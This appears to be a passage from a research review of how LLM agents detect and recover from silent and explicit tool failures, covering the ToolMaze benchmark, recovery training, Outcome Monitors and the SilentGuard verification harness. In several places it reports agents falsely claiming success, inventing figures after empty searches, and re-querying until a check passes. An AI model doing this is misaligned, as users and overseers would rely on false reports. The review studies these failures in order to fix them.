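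Retrying after a silent failure can also repeat an action that has already taken effect. When Kraishan corrupted a tool's reply, the action still went through. An agent that noticed something odd in the confirmation of a share purchase and placed the order again would have bought the shares twice, so noticing the fault could have done more harm than missing it. In as many as 22.2% of trials, agents followed a fault with at least three consecutive calls to one tool, although they rarely repeated exactly the same request.

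The agent can reduce the risk by checking whether an action has already happened before repeating it. If the $50 payment appears in the list of recent payments, the agent should not send it again. If it doesn't appear, it may still be processing, so it is sensible to wait briefly and check again.

A stronger safeguard is an idempotency key, an identifier that the harness attaches to the request. If the service receives a second request with the same key, it returns the first result instead of paying again. This works only if the service supports such keys and the harness reuses the key on a retry. Some actions are safe to repeat without a key, such as setting a thermostat to 20 degrees. Raising it by two degrees is not, because a repeat would raise it by four in total.

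### How ToolMaze tests recovery

Zhu and colleagues designed ToolMaze to test whether agents find the right repair. They built 270 simulated tools modelled on real services and created 400 tasks, 100 for each of four structures:

| Structure | Routes through the task | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | A single chain of tools with no alternative | 5.3 calls |
| C2 | One step has a substitute, either a single tool or a short series of tools | 5.8 calls |
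| C3 | Part of the task can use either of two different series of tools | 6.7 calls |
| C4 | A longer task combines several of these choices | 11 calls |

Each task comes in five versions, one with working tools and four with a fault. Explicit faults return an error such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" on the first call only, or one such as "Tool Permanently Removed" on every call. Silent faults return corrupted data, either once or every time. A language model wrote the corrupted data and was told to make it detectable by common sense or basic logic. For example, the data might give the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing, or a total of 10 above a list of two items.

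If several tools can do the same job, the fault hits whichever one the agent tries first and the others work, so the agent can't avoid the fault by luck. It recovers by retrying until a temporary fault clears or by switching to a working tool. In a C1 task with a permanent fault, there is no working alternative, so the agent should stop and report the problem.

The researchers tested nine models with a standard prompt and with a prompt that warned of tool failures and suggested how to respond. With the warning, the models recovered from this share of the faults they met:

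| Model | Explicit, temporary | Explicit, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 53% | 55% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 44% | 65% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 30% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90% | 48% | 29% | 22% |
| Five other open models | 58–83% | 26–39% | 10–17% | 8–18% |
| Average of all nine | 81% | 38% | 28% | 18% |

Most models could retry after a message reporting a temporary error. Permanent errors were much harder to handle, especially in C1 tasks, where the right response was to stop. With the standard prompt, the models handled 8 to 19% of permanent explicit errors correctly in C1 tasks, compared with 45 to 69% in C2 tasks, where they could switch to a substitute. In one C1 example, a model kept calling later tools after an earlier one had failed permanently.

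The warning made GPT-5.5 much better at stopping, and it handled 86% of these C1 errors correctly. But in C3 tasks, its recovery rate for permanent explicit errors fell from 11% to 5%, perhaps because it also stopped when another route was available.

Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in task completion when the tools worked, but only 5 points in recovery. Zhu and colleagues conclude that recovery is a separate skill that models don't gain from scale alone. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the models come from four companies and differ in more than size.

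### Whether overtrust explains the drop

Zhu and colleagues attribute the low recovery from silent faults to overtrust in corrupted outputs. The temporary faults support this best, because the agent can fix them by calling the tool again, whether or not there is an error message. On average, the models recovered from 81% of these faults with an error message and 28% without one. They clearly could retry, so most of the gap must come from failing to notice the corrupted data, or from noticing it and carrying on. The data also contained evidence of the fault, so the models were wrong to trust the data.

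The warning raised the recovery rate for temporary silent faults from 8% to 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 5% to 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. As in the test with the broken calculator, these models seem to have been able to catch many errors that they did not look for without a cue. In one example, a model put a corrupted cryptocurrency price straight into its calculation of a portfolio's value.

However, Zhu and colleagues inferred overtrust from recovery rates and examples, and did not separately measure whether models noticed the failures. In another of their examples, the model recognised that the data was corrupted but called the next tool anyway. Many agents in the RITE tests also noticed an error but did not check it. Panthi and Abdelfattah found that warnings about corrupted results improved completion on ToolMaze only when the warnings listed other tools to try, so part of the difficulty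 may be finding a repair.

The prompts may have contributed too, because both instructed the models never to replace a tool's result with their own knowledge. That could discourage a model from using its knowledge to question the result. Overtrust probably explains much of the drop for temporary faults. The evidence is weaker for permanent faults, because the models recovered from few of them even when the tool returned an explicit error message.

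### Training agents to recover

Developers usually train agents on examples where the tools work. Vuddanti and colleagues instead built more than 50,000 training examples, about 80% of which included a failure. They started with tasks from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use examples, and added faults such as timeouts, refused logins and malformed data. They cut each example off at the first failure and had GPT-5 write the rest, using a dictionary of more than 55 failures and suitable responses to them. GPT-5 might retry the call, correct a parameter, switch tools, or stop and explain the problem. It marked each corrective step with the tag "Recovery:".

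They then trained four open models with LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. The training minimised this loss:

```
L = L_SFT + λ × L_rec
```

`L_SFT` is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the text of the successful examples. `L_rec` measures the same thing for the text after the recovery tags, and λ sets its weight. Models trained on failures without recovery steps tended to retry once and did not learn to change plans or switch tools.

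When a trained agent meets an error, the system also looks up the most similar failure in the dictionary and applies the matching response. Gemma-3-12B's recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.86% according to the paper's abstract, or 89.68% according to its table of results. Much of that gain came from the dictionary:

| Model | Before training | Trained, without the dictionary | Trained, with the dictionary |
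|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 24% | 61% | 90% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 38% | 73% | 95% |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 50% | 81% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 49% | 80% |

A comparison system that had a list of prepared responses but no recovery training reached 76% with Gemma. Training also made false claims of success much rarer. Gemma made them after 71% of failures before training and after 17% with the full method.

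The main weakness is that GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools in the tests and graded the results against guidelines that listed the expected responses. The scores may therefore partly measure how closely an agent's recoveries resemble GPT-5's.

### From announced errors to silent ones

PALADIN's results provide little evidence about silent failures. The training examples included some obviously bad data, such as empty fields, but the paper doesn't report a separate recovery rate for replies that look successful. The dictionary is useful only after something signals an error, and a plausible count of 120 doesn't resemble any of its entries.

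Later training work also focuses on announced errors. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and receives higher rewards for better ones. The method collects these attempts, diagnoses execution errors (calls that fail to run properly) and trains the model to correct them.

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) modeled the faults in *Agent-Reflex* on real tool use. They logged 177,700 tool replies, of which 24,510 were errors, and planted the same kinds of errors in 557 simulated services. To make one type of training example, they returned a service to its state just before an agent's first mistake and gave the agent a hint based on successful runs. If the agent then completed the task, they kept the example but deleted the hint, so the trained model would learn to recover without one.

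An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with the full method scored 29.1 on AgentNoiseBench, which disrupts both user messages and tool replies. This was the highest score among the training methods compared. The overall score doesn't distinguish between recovering from an error message and catching a wrong value. Since the planted faults came from replies already identified as errors, the model may have learned to start checking only after an error message.

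Training on explicit errors should still help in part, because an agent that has learned to switch tools can do so after any failure it notices. But ToolMaze gives reason to doubt that this training would help agents notice more silent failures, since models that were good at retrying after an error message usually failed to retry after corrupted data. There seems to be no direct test of this yet. A test would train some agents only on explicit errors and compare them with agents without this training on silent failures. It would also compare them on correct results, because an agent that has learned to expect faults may start to reject good data.

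## Checks and warnings that expose silent failures

An agent that has learned to recover from error messages still needs a sign that something failed, and a plausible but wrong count doesn't provide one. Instead of training the agent, developers can change what it receives, either by making the tool report its own failures or by adding a check between the tool and the model.

### Making the tool report what it hides

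Many silent failures would become explicit errors if services rejected parameters they did not recognise. Dip and colleagues recommend this to API developers, and the large gain from their own name check suggests it could help a lot. They also recommend that services mark results they have cut short, so that a list of 100 records comes with a note that there are more.

Empty results need a different fix. As Li and colleagues point out, no HTTP status code distinguishes a search that found nothing from a filter that the service doesn't support. The service has to make the distinction in its reply. For the catalogue, the possible replies might look like this:

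```
{"status": "ok",    "records": [], "reason": "no_matches"}
{"status": "error", "reason": "unsupported_filter", "filter": "cond_b"}
{"status": "error", "reason": "search_did_not_run"}
```

Li and colleagues also tested what agents do without this information. In 94 runs, the agent's search of a commercial service ended with no rows, usually because the service used different terms. In 41% of these runs the agent told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. In 11 runs the agent tried another value before answering, but it tried only synonyms, and none of them was the service's own term. One agent dropped the filter and got 42,619,384 rows, which would be badly wrong as an answer to the filtered question.

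Their other advice is to give the model fewer parameters. When a tool had 20, two models filled in, on every call, a parameter whose value they could not know, such as a marker for the next page of results. Five other models never did this.

If a service's developers won't make these changes, a wrapper can make some of them. It can reject a filter that isn't on the service's published list and pass on an error instead of returning an empty list. But it can't report a limit that its programmer doesn't know about. Singh and colleagues suggest that tools and wrappers publish their missing functions and unsupported parameters in machine-readable form, and that wrappers and agents carry these limits through to the final answer, but they have not tested this.

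But if a service starts rejecting unknown parameters, older programs that still send one will stop working. The service could avoid this by running the request and listing the parameters it ignored. Unlike an error message, though, that reply would still contain the 120, and the model would have to read the list and decide not to use the number.

A harness can detect some failures by checking the text of a tool's reply. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) describes a component that does this after each tool call. It uses a language model to find replies that have status 200 but contain text such as "Service under maintenance", which agents often mistake for an answer. It would not catch the 120, which looks like any other count.

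### Why some prompts helped

Researchers have tested prompts under conditions that made errors easier or harder for the model to catch. Sun and colleagues added a disclaimer to their calculator test, which helped because the model had one result to judge and could often do the sum itself. Kraishan's similar instruction made no difference in longer tasks, where the model usually could not check a value this way. The status line that Sethi and colleagues tested worked well, but most of the bad replies in that test were visibly unusable, and the line gave the model an approved way not to answer.

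In Dip and colleagues' catalogue tests, seven open models given no help reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a fault. The rate was 72.3% with a checklist prompt, and 73.3% with a prompt that warned about ignored filters and allowed the model to say that the count could not be determined. Permission to abstain made little difference without evidence that something was wrong. When the harness supplied that evidence and the prompt gave the same permission, wrong answers fell to 18.2%.

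The researchers also told the models how to collect the evidence themselves with extra queries, and told them to abstain if they could not confirm the count. The open models still gave wrong answers in 56.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, which are more capable, gave wrong answers in only 4.5%, but their accuracy with a working catalogue fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. They seem to have abstained on most questions whether or not there was a fault.

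### Learning what a normal result looks like

Outcome Monitors, which Panthi and Abdelfattah introduced in August 2026, flag results that break a pattern found in earlier, correct results. A program goes through records of tasks where the tools worked, and keeps the patterns that held every time:

| Pattern | Evidence needed to keep it | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| A field repeats a value from the request | 2 examples | The reply is about a different flight number |
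| A number is always positive | 3 examples | A price is negative |
| A field has only a few possible values | 4 examples with at most 8 values | The currency is one never seen before |
| Two numbers have a fixed linear relation | 4 examples with at least 3 different values | A basket's subtotal doesn't fit the number of items |

The program also learns which fields each tool returns, their types, and the order of certain dates. It built the rules for ToolMaze from 400 fault-free tasks in less than two seconds, without calling a language model. The researchers never tested a task with rules learned from that same task.

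When a result breaks a rule, the monitor keeps the result and attaches a warning that names the rule and lists tools that could do the same job. In one case, a weather tool returned a temperature as text, though earlier replies had given it as a whole number. The warning named the field and listed two options, retrying the same tool or using a forecast tool from another provider, but the agent was free to ignore the warning.

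Panthi and Abdelfattah tested four models on 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent failures, all from the benchmark's two most complex structures. The warnings raised completion from 10.9% (35 of 320 runs) to 28.1% (90 of 320). All four models improved, as did a fifth tested separately. The models' standard prompt already told them to look out for faulty results, so the warnings helped beyond that advice. After a warning, agents switched to a listed substitute 49% of the time and retried the same tool 14% of the time.

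### What the warning has to contain

A further experiment looked for the part of the warning that did the work. Two DeepSeek models each did 57 tasks in three versions. To keep everything except the content the same, the researchers attached the warning to every tool result, whether or not it broke a rule:

| Warning on every result | Tasks completed (of 114) |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| "May be unreliable", with no tools listed | 30 |
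| The same, with a list of tools to use instead | 43 |

The list of tools produced the gain, and the warning alone had no measurable effect. Both models improved, but the effect was statistically clear for only one. In a separate comparison, a warning that named the exact fault did no better than a general one, but the samples were so small that the comparison could have missed a difference of up to about 18 percentage points.

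The list probably helped because no tool's description included its substitutes, although the agents could already call the other tools. The researchers took the substitutes from ToolMaze's public files. Outside ToolMaze, a developer would have to write the list by hand, and many tools have no substitute.

If the list matters more than the detection, a harness could attach it to everything, but that would mean about 600 warnings across each model's 57 tasks, compared with 80 to 91 when the monitor chose where to put them. The monitor was also compared with a second language model that reviewed each call before it ran. The monitor raised completion by 15 points and added 7% to the cost of running the agents, while the reviewer raised completion by less than 4 points and made the runs about six times as expensive.

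### Where learned rules fall short

In an audit, the learned rules caught 79.6% of ToolMaze's own faults and wrongly flagged 1.39% of correct results. These figures may overstate how well the rules work, since the rules could happen to fit the benchmark's faults. Panthi and Abdelfattah therefore had an author with no access to the rules write eight new types of fault, based on Wu's classification of real incidents. The rules caught about 46% of these new faults.

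The rules caught 83% of the faults that affected structured values, such as a field with the wrong type, but only 22% of those inside plausible text. With each model, they flagged 3 of 10 error pages passed off as content, the kind of fault behind the invented Hugging Face crisis. They missed all 16 cases of cut-off text. The agents completed about two thirds of their tasks with or without the monitor's warnings. But in about a fifth of the runs that the researchers could trace, the corrupted value reached a later tool call or the final answer, and most of those runs still counted as completed.

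The benefit of a warning also depends on whether the fault stops the agent from finishing. In a simulated shop where the tool returned an order status that didn't exist, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 12% of tasks without the warning and 40% with it. When the fault was a payment that didn't match the items, it completed 70% with or without the warning, which helped in nine of those tasks and did harm in nine others.

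False warnings can also do harm. The monitor raised false warnings in 14 of 114 runs with working tools. The agents completed 74 tasks both with and without the monitor, but five tasks succeeded only with it and five only without it.

To test the rules outside a benchmark, the researchers applied them to recorded replies from 427 public tools. The rules flagged 0.80% of the replies, including one from a flight service that had put an "invalid ident" error inside a reply marked as successful.

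The catalogue's value of 120 breaks none of these rules because it is a positive whole number in the usual field. When Dip and colleagues ran Outcome Monitors on their faulty catalogue, the rules fired in 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one, and 72.2% of the answers were wrong.

### A check that needs more than one reply

To catch the 120, the harness has to ask the catalogue more questions. Dip and colleagues' SilentGuard, from November 2026, automatically checks whether the counts with and without condition B add up to the total for condition A. This is an invariant, a property that every correct count must satisfy:

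```
N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Filter works:       30 +  90 = 120
Filter ignored:    120 + 120 ≠ 120
```

The check tests only whether the service answers three related questions consistently, so it can be run without knowing the right answer. A service that ignores the filter on condition B fails because it returns 120 for all three.

One such test isn't enough, because the result depends on which condition the harness reverses. Suppose it reverses condition A instead. The faulty service still ignores the filter on B, so it returns 280 for "B and not A" (every record that doesn't meet A) and 400 for B alone (the whole catalogue):

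```
N(A and B) + N(B and not A) = N(B)

Filter on B ignored:    120 + 280 = 400
```

The numbers add up, so the fault goes unnoticed. SilentGuard therefore repeats the test for every condition in the request, using two extra queries for each.

After each tool result, the harness goes through these steps:

1. If the result passes every check, the harness gives it to the model unchanged.
2. If it fails, the harness sends the same call once more, and passes on the new result if that one passes.
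3. If the second result fails an exact check, such as the sum above, the harness removes the count and tells the model that it could not be verified.
4. If the second result fails only a learned rule, like those in Outcome Monitors, the model gets the result with a warning, because the rule itself may be wrong.

The harness passes explicit errors straight to the model. If a service publishes its list of parameters, the harness also rejects requests with unknown parameter names before they run.

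The last two steps depend on how likely a false alarm is. SilentGuard estimates this as 1/(*n* + 2) for a rule that held in *n* correct examples, and withholds the result if the estimate is 1% or less. A learned rule would need at least 98 examples to meet that threshold. None in the tests had more than 52, so the harness withheld results only after exact checks.

Even after the number is removed, the model could query for the records that meet condition A alone, get a verified 120, and report that. The harness therefore accepts a count only if it comes from a verified query with at least as many conditions as any other query in the run. After two rejections, it answers that the count cannot be determined.

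### Warning compared with withholding

The main test used 36 questions about the catalogue, with two or three conditions each, and six types of fault. Every fault repeated on every call. Seven open models gave these results, where "working catalogue" means runs without a fault:

| Method | Wrong count | Correct count | No count | Correct with a working catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
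| Warning from the check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning, and the model may abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

(Some faults happened not to change a particular count, which explains the correct answers without a guard.)

The warning came from the same check that SilentGuard uses, so the models had good evidence that the count was wrong, but most of them still reported that count. They had not simply overlooked the warning, since in runs with an earlier version, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

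Permission to abstain greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the rate of wrong answers ranged from 0% for one model to 59% for another. With SilentGuard, no model exceeded 4%. A developer who relies on a warning has to test it with each model, while withholding depends much less on how the model responds.

A second experiment shows that withholding doesn't work without evidence either. A separate language model judged whether each count was trustworthy. The researchers varied whether this judge had the results of the extra queries, and whether its verdict was only advice or made the harness block the count. These are the shares of wrong answers:

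| | Verdict is advice | Harness blocks the count |
|---|---|---|
| Judge has only the request and the reply | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge also has the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Only the combination helped. When the judge had the evidence but could only advise, the agents reported 77.4% of the counts it had flagged.

Hiding the wrong number from the agent also matters. In one variant, the harness accepted only verified counts but still showed the count that failed the check in its reply. Wrong answers rose to 8.8% on average and to almost 25% for one model. The agents often kept sending different queries until one passed the check and then reported its count.

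These results seem to conflict with those for Outcome Monitors, where a warning more than doubled completion. Differences between the tasks explain much of this. On the ToolMaze tasks, another tool could often do the job and the warning named it, whereas every query to the faulty catalogue hit the same fault. When Dip and colleagues added a list of recovery tools to their own warning, wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 37.2%. Correct answers also fell, from 14.1% to 9.8%, because most of the agents that stopped reporting the wrong count gave no count.

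Withholding flagged results also loses its advantage when the check is unreliable, because a false alarm hides good data the agent needs. On 80 ToolMaze tasks where only learned rules were available, agents completed 32.1% when the harness withheld flagged results and 33.5% when it attached a warning to them.

### More capable models

Dip and colleagues repeated part of the test with the three GPT-5.6 models, which are older than GPT-6 Astra. Without a guard, they gave wrong counts slightly less often than the open models, in 70.2% of runs with a fault. SilentGuard lowered this to 0.5%. The share of wrong answers varied widely between the models until the harness withheld the count:

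| Model | No guard | Warning | Warning, may abstain | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Of the three models, Sol did worst without a warning but was by far the best at acting on one. A model that accepts silent failures may therefore still respond well to evidence of a failure, and testing it without a warning won't show this.

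The warning also lowered these models' accuracy with a working catalogue from 92.1% to 71.8%, although the check raised no false alarms on correct counts when the researchers ran it without a model. With SilentGuard, accuracy was 98.1%. The researchers ran these tests on a company's internal platform and can publish only the totals, so outsiders can't investigate the cause of the drop. All three models also come from one developer.

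### What the user gets instead of a wrong answer

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. In runs with a fault, 95.8% ended without a count, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. When a service gives the same wrong number to every query, ending without a count is probably the best available result, but the user still doesn't learn how many records there are.

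How much this matters depends on how common faults are. Dip and colleagues calculated that if a quarter of tasks had a fault, agents without a guard would answer 90% of the tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% and get 3.3% of those wrong.

The researchers also tried a harness that repairs the count by calculating it another way. If the filter for "A and B" fails, for example, it might subtract the records that meet A but not B from all those that meet A. On the faults it was designed for, this gave 57.3% correct answers and 3.0% wrong ones, which is more useful than abstaining. But on six types of fault that the researchers wrote afterwards, the repair produced 49 wrong counts and marked them as verified, so a user would have no reason to doubt them.

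The extra queries take time. A request with two conditions needs four extra queries, and one with three needs six. A run with a fault took 18.9 seconds with SilentGuard and 9.2 without, and used almost three times as much text. A judge model took 47.2 seconds. The harness can save queries by testing the conditions in random order and stopping at the first failure. This caught just as many faults, with an average of 2.3 extra queries on faulty results. A correct result still needs all the queries, which could be a problem with a service that charges for each call or limits usage.

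Sending every call twice is a simpler alternative. On ToolMaze, it did better than SilentGuard when the fault cleared after one or two calls, but it did not help with the catalogue's permanent faults. It also repeated bookings, payments and messages an average of 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

### Wrong counts that still add up

A service can be wrong and consistent at the same time. Suppose condition B is that a sample belongs to "batch_1", and the service matches any batch whose name starts with those characters, including "batch_10". If 12 extra records in condition A match this way, the service returns 42 instead of 30. It also leaves those 12 out when the harness asks for the records that don't match:

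```
Prefix matching:    42 + 78 = 120
Stale index:        26 + 90 = 116
```

The check can't catch the out-of-date index in the second line, which lacks four new records. Every query uses the same index, so the sum is correct for last week's catalogue. The check also can't help if the model omits condition B and queries only condition A, since the service then returns results for the query it received.

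Dip and colleagues tested six new types of fault by running the harness without a model on 216 counts. SilentGuard reduced the share of wrong counts from 61.1% to 24.5%, a much smaller improvement than on the faults it was designed for. All 53 remaining wrong counts came from faults that kept the sum intact. The share of correct counts also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%, partly because a fault can disrupt the extra queries while leaving the original count right.

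An exact check can raise a false alarm too. If condition B is unknown for 10 of the 120 records, many databases leave those records out of both "B" and "not B". A correct service would then return 30 and 80, which add up to only 110. SilentGuard doesn't account for missing values. Estimated totals, or totals that change between queries, can also cause false alarms, although the counts added up correctly in all 25 queries the researchers tried on live services.

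### Real services and tools without an invariant

SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% on nine real research APIs with one wrong filter name in the documentation. It also raised correct answers to 69.5%, because the agents could fix their requests. The counting check contributed little, since rejecting unknown parameter names alone left 21.0% of answers wrong.

The remaining errors came mostly from four services that take filters inside a search string, where a list of parameter names helps little. On NCBI's gene database, 57% of the answers were still wrong. Some agents wrote a different but self-consistent query, such as one that searched for a plain word instead of using the proper field.

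For the wrong date format on iNaturalist, where checking names had no effect, the harness changed the filter's value and repeated the query. An unchanged count suggests that the service ignored the filter. This test lowered wrong answers from 97.1% to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct, and nearly all the remaining ones were abstentions.

Many tools offer no exact check of this kind. Dip and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 13 public APIs and judged that 61 of 84 operations had such a check. All 43 search and list operations did, but only 5 of the 16 that look up a single item by its identifier. A request for one account balance, for example, has no counterpart whose result must add up with it. The APIs were also well documented, and the researchers expect the share to be lower for tools that return free text.

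For such tools, a harness can still check what the agent does with the result. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a program that checks that every sum of money in an agent's output comes from a tool result or from arithmetic on such results, much like the monitor in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. The program raised no false alarms in 25 healthy runs and caught an invented figure that the researchers had inserted. But if the tool returns $52 instead of $25, the program accepts the $52 because it came from a tool result. Catching that error requires a source outside the tool, such as a receipt or a second database.
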